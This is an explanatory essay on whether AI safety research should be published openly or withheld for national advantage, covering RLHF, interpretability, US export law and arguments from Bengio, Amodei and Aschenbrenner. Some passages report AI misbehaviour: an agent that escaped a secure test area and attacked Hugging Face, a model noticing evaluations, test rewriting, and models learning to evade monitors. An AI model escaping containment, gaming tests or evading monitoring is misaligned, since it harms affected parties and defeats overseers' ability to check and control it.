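# National Competition and the Open Publication of AI Safety Research

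## What safety research is and how its publication can be restricted

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do some of it. Much of the rest comes from the companies that build the most capable models, since they have the models to study. Like other computer scientists, safety researchers have mostly shared their results by posting papers online, often with code, but they have no general duty to publish. A company can keep a technique secret, and the United States government has several legal means of keeping one from foreigners, some of which apply even to what a researcher tells a foreign colleague in the same office.

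Alignment research tries to get a system to pursue the aims its developers or users have in mind, for example by training a coding assistant to admit that a test fails rather than rewrite the test so that it passes. Interpretability means explaining what happens inside a trained model in terms people can check, for example by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a false answer. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model software with a known flaw, in a sealed environment, and count how often it writes a working attack.

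Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment method that later arguments depend on, starts from a language model that has only learned to continue text. Developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt and pay people to choose the better one. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They fit the scores so that σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) matches the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Then they adjust the language model to write answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty when it drifts far from its starting point. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. The result depends on what the raters prefer. Favoring refusals of dangerous requests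 makes the model safer, while favoring clear and relevant answers makes it a better product, and developers usually want both from the same round of training. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When a safety technique also makes a system more powerful or useful, the gain is called capability spillover.

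### What a laboratory can release or withhold

Publishing safety research can mean releasing the idea, the detailed method and code, the test results, or access to the model itself. A laboratory can decide separately whether to release each of these, and each is useful to different people.

An interpretability project from May 2024 shows the difference. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a network called a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder represents that activity as a combination of a few "features" out of millions, and the researchers hoped each feature would correspond to something a person can name. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers set this feature to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

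An outsider who has only the idea can try it on another model whose internals they can read. Google DeepMind released autoencoders for its own open-weight Gemma 2 models that summer. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.) The detailed method and code save the outsider time and failed runs, since much of the difficulty lies in settings that a short description leaves out. Test results, here the catalogue of features and the experiments on them, let a reader judge whether the technique works and see what it found, such as features for insecure code and for flattery. But a reader cannot recheck the results without access, which can be partial. For about a day, the public could chat with a version of Claude in which Anthropic had amplified the bridge feature. That was enough to see the effect but not nearly enough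 to look for other features. Anthropic kept the weights and the trained autoencoders private.

A rival laboratory with a strong model of its own gains most from the idea and the method, while an outside auditor checking whether a particular model is safe needs the results and access to the model. How much a policy of withholding "safety research" from competitors hinders them or auditors therefore depends on which of these parts it covers.

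### Classification and the directive of 1985

The US government's most direct tool is classification. An official marks information as secret, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, controls or pays for.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology for military use, and officials and scientists fought over whether the government should therefore restrict unclassified university science as well. A Physics Today editorial of the time, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, dated the debate to a 1976 Defense Science Board report. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson then studied the leakage and concluded that a significant transfer had occurred, but that universities and open scientific communication had played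 only a minor part in it.

The Reagan administration responded with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually cited as NSDD-189. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must do so through classification, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant. Agencies may not restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for research it contracts out, in a memorandum reproduced in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

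NSDD-189 gives a company's alignment team little protection. It governs federally funded research, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it has never protected an unpublished method on a company's internal server. It also allows restrictions that are based on a statute, as export controls are.

### Export licences

That statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology." *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the core of the definition of technology as "information necessary" for the development or use of an item that the regulations cover. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that this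 definition applies whether an engineer or an AI model produced the information.

Whether an item is "subject to the EAR" and whether exporting it requires a licence are separate questions that are easy to confuse. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, everything in the United States and everything of US origin is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. Exports of these items often need no licence. Whether they do depends on the item's entry in the Commerce Control List, its destination, its recipient and its use. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry is labelled EAR99, and exporters can send most EAR99 items to most places without a licence.

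The entry closest to AI research is number 4E091, for model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide, describes it as covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires a licence for every destination and excludes open-weight models. BIS created the entry in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule, and that May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" because Commerce had not carried out the rulemaking needed to remove it, though many lawyers now write as though it were gone. The entry was still in Part 734 in mid-August 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported a plan to rescind the rule formally by the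 end of the fiscal year in September.

### Deemed exports and letters

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through a document or conversation that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to releases to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

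This part of export law affects daily work at AI laboratories most directly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though many of them will hold green cards or US passports. Where a release does need a licence, the employer files a separate application for each person, with a résumé, and must keep that person away from the controlled work until the application is decided. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China. Companies in other industries handle these requirements with technology control plans, which are written procedures on who may see what, backed by screening and access logs.

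BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a given export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment period. The government does not publish the letters, and before 2026 it used them fairly regularly for chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In June 2026 Commerce used one to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks.

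That letter raised the question of whether using a model counts as receiving its technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a rival can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can also work backwards from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. But both the essay and Rozenshtein treat copies of the weights as the natural target of a control. On this reading, the legal case for restricting method, code and weights is stronger than the case for restricting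 the use of a model through a chat window.

### The exclusions for published work and fundamental research

Two exclusions take most academic science out of the EAR. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the regulations, once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The section also covers manuscripts, so a researcher can send a draft to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer without a licence, provided the researcher intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software, or files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

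Section 734.8 protects work at an earlier stage. Technology or software that results from fundamental research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, provided the researchers have not agreed to limits meant to protect a company's secrets or the country's security. A rejected paper still qualifies, according to BIS's *What technologies are considered "fundamental research"?*. Research loses the exclusion if the researchers promise not to publish or need someone's permission to do so. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its staff that accepting limits on the citizenship of the research team has the same effect.

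Some reviews before publication are harmless. A sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, and anyone may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. Federal laboratories may run their own clearance systems.

Under a note to section 734.8 of the EAR, a company's research results become subject to the regulations once it decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. A laboratory therefore brings an alignment method under export law by keeping it secret, and can remove it from that law by releasing it to everyone, including rivals.

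### A worked case

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa joins an alignment team at a US company. In her first week she reads an internal document that describes a new training method and includes the source code. Six months later the company posts the paper and the code on a public website.

Whether a release to her is a deemed export depends first on her immigration status. If she had a green card, it would not be one. If she had become a British citizen after becoming an Indian one, any release would count as an export to the United Kingdom, because only her most recent citizenship counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explfains this rule with almost the same example.

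The answer also depends on what the company intended to do with the method on the day she read the document. If the team intended to publish and was free to, the document was outside the EAR and she could read it like any paper. If the company had decided to keep it proprietary, the document was subject to the EAR and her reading it was a deemed export to India. Quite possibly nobody had decided, and section 734.8 gives no clear answer for that case. Company approval procedures add to the uncertainty, because a manager who asks whether a paper would help a competitor, or whether the technique is too dangerous to spread, is not carrying out any of the reviews that the section lists as harmless. Under an older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), company research counted as fundamental to the extent that researchers could release it "without restriction or delay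 based on proprietary concerns". BIS replaced that wording in 2016.

Even if her reading was a deemed export, it probably needed no licence. Entry 4E091 covers model weights, not training methods, so the method is EAR99 unless another entry covers it. Someone might still argue that the method is necessary for developing a listed item, which is a question for engineers as much as lawyers, or the government might send a letter requiring a licence. If her work also gave her a copy of a large closed model's weights, those would fall under 4E091, which is still law but which nobody enforces.

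Once the company posts the method, what it posted is published and outside the EAR for everyone, in India, China or anywhere else. Section 734.7 does not require the company to ask permission first. The outcome is less clear if BIS has already sent the company a letter requiring a licence for the method, because the section describes technology that is already public and the letter would be meant to prevent the method from becoming public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for a company in that position, which falls short of a guarantee.

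Publication probably does not excuse an earlier breach. The notes to section 734.8 let research qualify "once" the restrictions on it have ended, which suggests that it qualifies only from then on. Research outside the EAR can still be restricted in other ways. A question-and-answer supplement that BIS has since withdrawn from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) considered a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The paper was outside the EAR, but the scientist could still face penalties under other laws for publishing in breach of the grant's controls.

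Posting also removes only the posted material from the EAR's scope. If the company released the paper but not the code, the code is still proprietary and subject to the EAR. The same is true of unwritten technical know-how that a colleague explains to her over lunch.

### The competitiveness framing

Under the competitiveness framing, safety research helps one country beat another because reliable, well-understood systems sell better and armies and public agencies can trust them with more. On this view, a method for making models safer is a national asset, much like a chip design, and a rival that gets it for free benefits while the country loses its advantage. The open questions are whether this framing leads laboratories and governments to withhold safety techniques and, if so, what people lose.

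## The case for publishing safety research to everyone, rivals included

Many researchers argue that a country gains when its rivals build safer AI, and that it should not guard safety knowledge as a national asset. The strongest version of this view is that laboratories should publish what they learn about safety for anyone to use. Four independent arguments support it, though the best-known organizations that make these arguments mostly ask for less than full publication.

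### A rival's accident can hurt everyone

In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. The group included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that losing control of advanced AI or using it maliciously could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Because these risks are global, the signatories wrote, states should recognise AI safety as a "global public good", economists' term for something that benefits people everywhere, such as a stable climate.

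A country can have a self-interested reason to publish safety research that its rivals will use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's laboratories have a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost the United States $500 billion. If an American laboratory publishes a technique that cuts the chance to 1.5 percent, the United States gains an expected 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, even though the rival pays nothing for it. More generally, publishing benefits a country when Δp × H > L, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident abroad, H is the harm the accident would do at home, and L is what the country loses by giving up its lead in the technique.

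*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. It came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), adds that a few well-publicised incidents anywhere can make people everywhere wary of a technology. On this view, American companies would lose customers even after an accident that did all its direct damage inside China. The fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, used the example of Chernobyl, which still damages the reputation of nuclear power although modern reactors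 are far safer.

There is some evidence that one developer's accident can affect others. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an autonomous agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that another firm, Modal, knew of attempts by the same agent to compromise users of its platforms. The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, and it is little evidence of how likely one is. But the agent reached its targets over computer networks, which cross national borders.

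### Knowledge as a public good

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether an owner can keep people out (excludability). Ocean fish are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A satellite network is a "club good", because many people can use it at once but the owner can exclude them. A stable climate is a public good, because it is neither rivalrous nor excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), whose sixteen authors include scholars at Oxford, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, applies this scheme to AI.

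A secret safety technique is a club good. A second laboratory can use it without making it less useful to the first, so it is wasteful for any laboratory to have to rediscover the technique or do without it.

How much the waste matters depends on how separate efforts combine, and Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns. In a weakest-link problem, the world is only as safe as its least safe developer. Disease control works roughly this way, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. The leading laboratory adds nothing by improving further, but it can raise the minimum by sharing its methods with those behind. In a best-shot problem, the highest safety level counts, as when one team makes a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). One discovery is enough if it is shared with the others. In an aggregate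 problem, the efforts add up, so every developer's contribution helps.

The weakest-link pattern is also a reason to publish openly instead of sharing research among a few leading companies, since nobody knows in advance which developer will be the weakest. US export rules are another reason, because they cover a proprietary method that a company sends privately to a Chinese laboratory but not one that it posts publicly.

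The same theory implies that a company has a reason to do too little safety research and wait for others, because it pays the whole cost of its own research and captures only part of the benefit. Expecting it to publish everything could make this worse, as Blomquist and colleagues concede. To address this, the Venice scientists, whose recommendations Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed international funds for safety and verification research that would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending. Without such funding, the argument for publishing is stronger for research that companies have already done than for research they have yet to pay for.

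The argument also relies on a narrow sense of "no loss". Developers who publish a technique can still use it, but they may lose a lead over competitors who now have it too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that sharing much of what safety researchers learn comes at "little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for a test procedure, but much less so for a safety technique that also greatly improves capabilities.

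### Methods that outsiders cannot test

A laboratory that keeps a safety method secret has to find the flaws in it alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that many people think risk analysis is more likely to identify risks when it includes independent review. It also warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

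Safety methods have become harder to check because models sometimes appear to recognize tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that when the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment. A training method that taught a model to behave well only during tests would look like a success to the people who built both the method and the tests. Publication lets outside researchers try the method on other models, with tests its developers did not think of. In other fields, secret methods have had flaws that their owners missed.

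Outsiders see what developers choose to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive a model's training data or internals, or even basic documentation of how the company trained and deployed it. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access to some Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release.

A company could meet the need for outside testing without publishing anything, by letting in more auditors under confidentiality agreements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes safeguards of this kind, but warns that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. Confidential audits are also weaker than publication because the company picks the auditor, and other laboratories using a similar method may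 never hear that the audited method failed.

The argument largely succeeds for tools that let states check each other's claims, for example about large training runs. The Venice scientists want international teams to develop and stress-test such tools so that all sides trust them. Keeping the tools secret from a rival would defeat their purpose, because Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a reading from an American device that Chinese engineers could not take apart, and the same is true in reverse.

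### Researchers outside the leading laboratories

Researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller companies rely on publications because they cannot study the most capable models from the inside. Blomquist and colleagues point out that even advances a company restricts for a time tend to influence everyone's practice eventually.

Publishing safety research matters even to people who never read it, because makers of open-weight models can use it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can strip out most of their safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights after release. The hardest safeguard to remove is filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints in full, asks developers and researchers to improve such filters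 for biological knowledge and release open-source versions. A small company could then use one of these instead of building its own or going without.

Outsiders may come to depend on publications even more. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 participants who clearly said what they expected laboratories to do with models capable of AI research, half expected laboratories to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant called internal-only deployment a big risk factor because "there's just less information". These are guesses from a small group, but if the half who expected internal use are right, outside researchers will know the most important systems mainly through what their owners write about them.

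Anyone who wants a laboratory to publish its results to every university in the world has to accept that rival laboratories will get them too.

### What the expert statements actually ask for

None of these documents calls on laboratories to publish all their safety research. The Venice statement calls for incident reporting, joint research, and independent auditors with enough access to staff, systems and records to verify developers' claims. It also calls for "privacy-preserving and secure" ways to check those claims, which would be unnecessary if developers kept no secrets.

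The Singapore documents support sharing in "areas of mutual interest", such as risk thresholds, evaluations and some verification mechanisms, but the wording has grown more cautious. In 2025 Song and colleagues defined these areas as research that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". A year later the definition was research that developers "have minimal downside risks in collaborating on", and the executive summary added "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

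Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure to spread the main methods while withholding sensitive details. The *International AI Safety Report* provides evidence in favour of publication but does not endorse it, because the report makes no policy recommendations. Its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a list that includes China but not the United States.

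Advocates of full publication therefore have to explain why selective sharing is not enough. The best reason is probably that an exception for sensitive intellectual property lets each company decide what is sensitive, and a company under competitive pressure can call almost any useful technique sensitive.

### Accidents and misuse

An aligned system does what the people who control it want. In RLHF, for instance, raters could reward a model for planning a cyberattack well rather than for refusing to help. A published method that makes a rival's systems less likely to get out of control may also give that rival's army or secret police a more reliable tool.

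Bengio, Clare and colleagues separate malfunctions, which include loss of control, from malicious use. The argument from shared harm fits malfunctions well, because hardly anyone wants them. For malicious use, it depends on who the user is. If criminals use a Chinese company's model to attack hospitals, the Chinese and American governments both want that model to have better safeguards. The London statement addresses this case by calling on the United States and China in particular to coordinate against "non-state actors", people and groups without government authority. However, it would restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to vetted users, which is a clear exception to openness.

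If the rival government is itself the attacker, sharing alignment methods does nothing to stop it and may help it. Such a government expects to benefit from the attack, although Song and colleagues write that no country benefits when "malicious actors are enabled".

Supporters of publication reply that a rival government will build powerful systems anyway and has every reason to make them obey. In their view, withholding safety methods may slow the rival a little, but also raises the chance that it deploys something it cannot control, which would be bad for everyone. American officials faced a related choice over whether to share permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Supporters can also point out that much safety research, such as incident reports and tests for dangerous capabilities, does little to make a weapon more obedient.

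Chinese leaders say they want to keep AI under control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit, quotes Xi Jinping's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) also says that AI must always remain under human control. These statements suggest that Chinese laboratories would have official support for using published safety methods, though they do not show that any laboratory would use them. "Human control" can also mean control by the state, which worries opponents of sharing. The disagreement is largely about whether a rival is more dangerous if it loses control of its AI or if it keeps control and uses the AI aggressively.

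### What would have to be true

The condition for publishing must also include M, the extra harm a rival could do on purpose with systems it controls better. Publishing is then worthwhile when Δp × H > L + M.

Δp may be the weakest part of the case. A published method lowers the chance of an accident abroad only if the rival lacks it, would not soon find it alone, and actually uses it. The rival must also keep the added safety instead of giving it up to move faster. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. They call the science on child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature and say that the obstacles to progress are standardisation and adoption. Publishing another paper will change little where these are the obstacles.

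H has to be large, so serious accidents must be able to do much of their damage outside the country where they start. L has to be small, which depends on how much capability each technique brings with it. M depends on the rival's intentions as well as the technique, so whether a given paper is worth publishing could change from one decade to another.

The other arguments depend on different facts. Outside testing helps only if people outside the leading laboratories have the skill, computing power and models to do it, and if the laboratories listen to their findings. Someone also has to keep funding research that its authors cannot own. But a person who thinks catastrophic accidents abroad are unlikely can still favour publication because of outside testing, since a faulty safety method often first endangers the customers and neighbours of the laboratory that invented it.

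## The case for treating safety research as a national advantage

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and in April it asked for comments on a federal strategy for AI research. This gave researchers who wanted money for interpretability a reason to explain how it would help the United States lead, and several did. Most of the documents that present safety research as a national advantage come from those few months. They all argue that the country needs more of this research than its companies supply, but they discuss much less who should get to read the results.

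### What the authors asked for

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) made the boldest claim, that whoever learns to understand what models know will beat those who only train them. They compared the big American AI companies to AOL, which sold access to the internet and lost to companies such as Google that made sense of what was on it. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Researchers extracted new concepts from it and taught them to leading grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion.

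Bau and colleagues then complained that American companies were blocking this work. Interpretability researchers need to see a model's internal calculations, but in March 2025 Meta was the only large American provider that released big models openly. Researchers studying reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly used R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although OpenAI had built such models first. Bau and colleagues proposed a standard for access based on the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. A researcher sends analysis code to the provider's secure servers, where it runs beside the model and can read or change the calculations as the model answers. The provider keeps the weights, monitors the code and limits how much data leaves. They also asked for federal funding for the Fabric, a working group on standards and public computing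 power for interpretability.

The competitiveness framing led these authors to ask for more openness, within limits. They want outsiders to be able to study American models but want to stop "copycats" from taking the weights.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more people in companies and universities to work on interpretability, a light rule requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and export controls on chips to China. The disclosure rule would let companies learn from each other. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in interpretability too. He wanted to restrict China's access to hardware but involve the whole scientific community in the research.

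The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* followed in June. It starts from a warning by the bipartisan National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021, that leaders will not adopt unpredictable AI systems and operators will not use them. The memo compares Amodei's estimate that reliable interpretability is 5 to 10 years away with forecasts of human-level AI by 2027. If both are right, the government will have to choose between deploying powerful systems it does not understand and falling behind. The Federation recommends research funding, joint projects between agencies and interpretability groups, and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing, where agencies could count opacity against a system.

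Later that month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar case in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms, but CNAS expected them to neglect some research that the country needs. It asked the government to fund work that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish.

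### One plan with both tendencies

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), puts the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's passage on interpretability, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives a military reason for the research. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan therefore proposes a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also proposes a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

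In its plan, the White House called open-weight models essential for academic work, wanted agencies to publish guidelines on evaluations, and did not propose to restrict safety research. But it also wanted to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security, and to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". An official could quote the plan to support either publishing a new alignment method or withholding it.

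American officials have kept to this framing since. Ahead of a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) described the plan as a way to advance "American dominance in AI". In June 2026 the White House issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security (cited in *Who Does Withholding Delay*, 2026). Chinese leaders have also called for AI to stay under human control, but a government can want that without seeing it as a competitive advantage. There is less evidence that Chinese officials think safety methods should be kept from Americans.

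### Locking down the laboratories

The best-known call for secrecy came a year before the plan. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that companies would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aschenbrenner, who had spent the previous year on alignment research at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that American laboratories were about as secure as startups.

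He wanted to protect model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI, such as new kinds of reinforcement learning and the use of synthetic data. He estimated that within a few years these secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and that a spy could pass on the main recipe in a one-hour call. He proposed cutting data centres off from the internet, vetting staff strictly, and having all research staff work in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use. He predicted that without such measures the main breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether he was right.

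His list of secrets does not include alignment. In his chapter on the subject, he complains that only a few dozen researchers are seriously working on it, and he draws on published work, including a paper he helped write at OpenAI. That paper tested whether a small model could supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Yet his security measures would also apply to alignment researchers, who would work in the same guarded rooms and know only what their own project required. He says safety researchers invented RLHF, which he considers the biggest breakthrough in AI's commercial success. A future safety technique with similar commercial value could therefore also count as an algorithmic secret.

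Aschenbrenner supports his case with a story about the atomic bomb that he takes from the writer Richard Rhodes. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and because his colleagues had no American figures to check against, they turned to heavy water, which set their project back. As he tells it, secrecy worked because it left a rival's mistake uncorrected. That was the purpose with the bomb, but a rival's uncorrected mistake in a safety technique could cause the accident that everyone wants to avoid.

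*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how officials and companies that see AI as military infrastructure come to treat disclosure of a model's design, training data or weights as a security weakness. Both papers discuss AI research or models in general rather than safety techniques in particular.

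### An argument for guarding safety techniques

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the 2025 documents call on the United States to keep safety techniques as such from foreigners. The case for doing so has to be assembled from points they make for other purposes. It is worth assembling because an official who accepts those points could easily conclude that safety techniques should be withheld too.

If unpredictability keeps AI out of high-stakes uses, as the Federation and the White House believe, then a method that makes models predictable is close to a military technology. A country that publishes it may remove the main obstacle to its rival's military using AI. This conclusion about publishing is a reconstruction, since the Federation used the same premise to argue for grants and purchasing rules. The argument assumes that a rival will wait for reliable systems, but a government that feels it is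 losing may deploy unreliable ones. A country also may not gain from putting AI into its forces sooner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and could tempt some of them to hand decisions about nuclear launches to AI.

The lead-time argument has more developed support. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe. Aschenbrenner also imagined a six-month delay for alignment work, and thought that a two-month lead would leave no room for safety. Both wanted to keep the lead by protecting things other than safety research. Amodei wanted to protect chips, and Aschenbrenner wanted to protect weights and algorithmic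 secrets.

A little arithmetic shows when the argument would apply to safety techniques. Suppose a country leads by T months and needs s months of extra safety work before its next big step. It can afford the pause if T is greater than s. Publishing a technique shortens the lead by d months, because rivals also get any capability that comes with it. But it may also shorten the safety work by r months, because outsiders improve the technique or find its flaws. The margin after publication is

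(T − d) − (s − r),

so publishing reduces the margin only if d is greater than r. Take invented values of 3 months for d and 1 month for r. With a 24-month lead and 6 months of safety work, publishing cuts the margin from 18 months to 16, which the country can easily afford. With a 2-month lead there is no time for the pause whether the country publishes or not. Publication makes the difference only when the lead is slightly longer than the pause, for example 7 months, where the margin falls from plus 1 to minus 1.

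The actual lead may be within or below that narrow range, if the 3-to-12-month lag of open-weight models is a guide, since Chinese laboratories make many of the strongest ones. It is also doubtful that companies would use a lead to work on safety. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says he is "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries could slow down to address risk, because AI is worth so much money. Aschenbrenner wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. If American companies are mainly racing each other, they will probably use an extra month's lead over China to work on their next product. Withholding safety techniques would then harm outsiders without giving anyone time to be careful.

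The risk of attack is another reason for secrecy. Amodei writes that trial and error is the only way to find a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Someone with the exact filter, its training data and its thresholds could run those trials without the company noticing. Aschenbrenner makes the related point that developers should avoid training a model against their monitoring tools, because it may learn to evade them. This supports hiding the settings of a safeguard that is in use, at least for a while. But attackers can be American too, so this risk is no reason to divide researchers by nationality. It also does little to justify hiding evidence about whether the safeguard works. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a comparison with medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they synthesise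 the drug.

### Knowledge as a bargaining chip

Aschenbrenner thought the United States should offer China a deal if it became clear that America would win the race to superintelligence. America would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He compared this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons. He dismissed a treaty before that point as "fanciful", because a government that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead.

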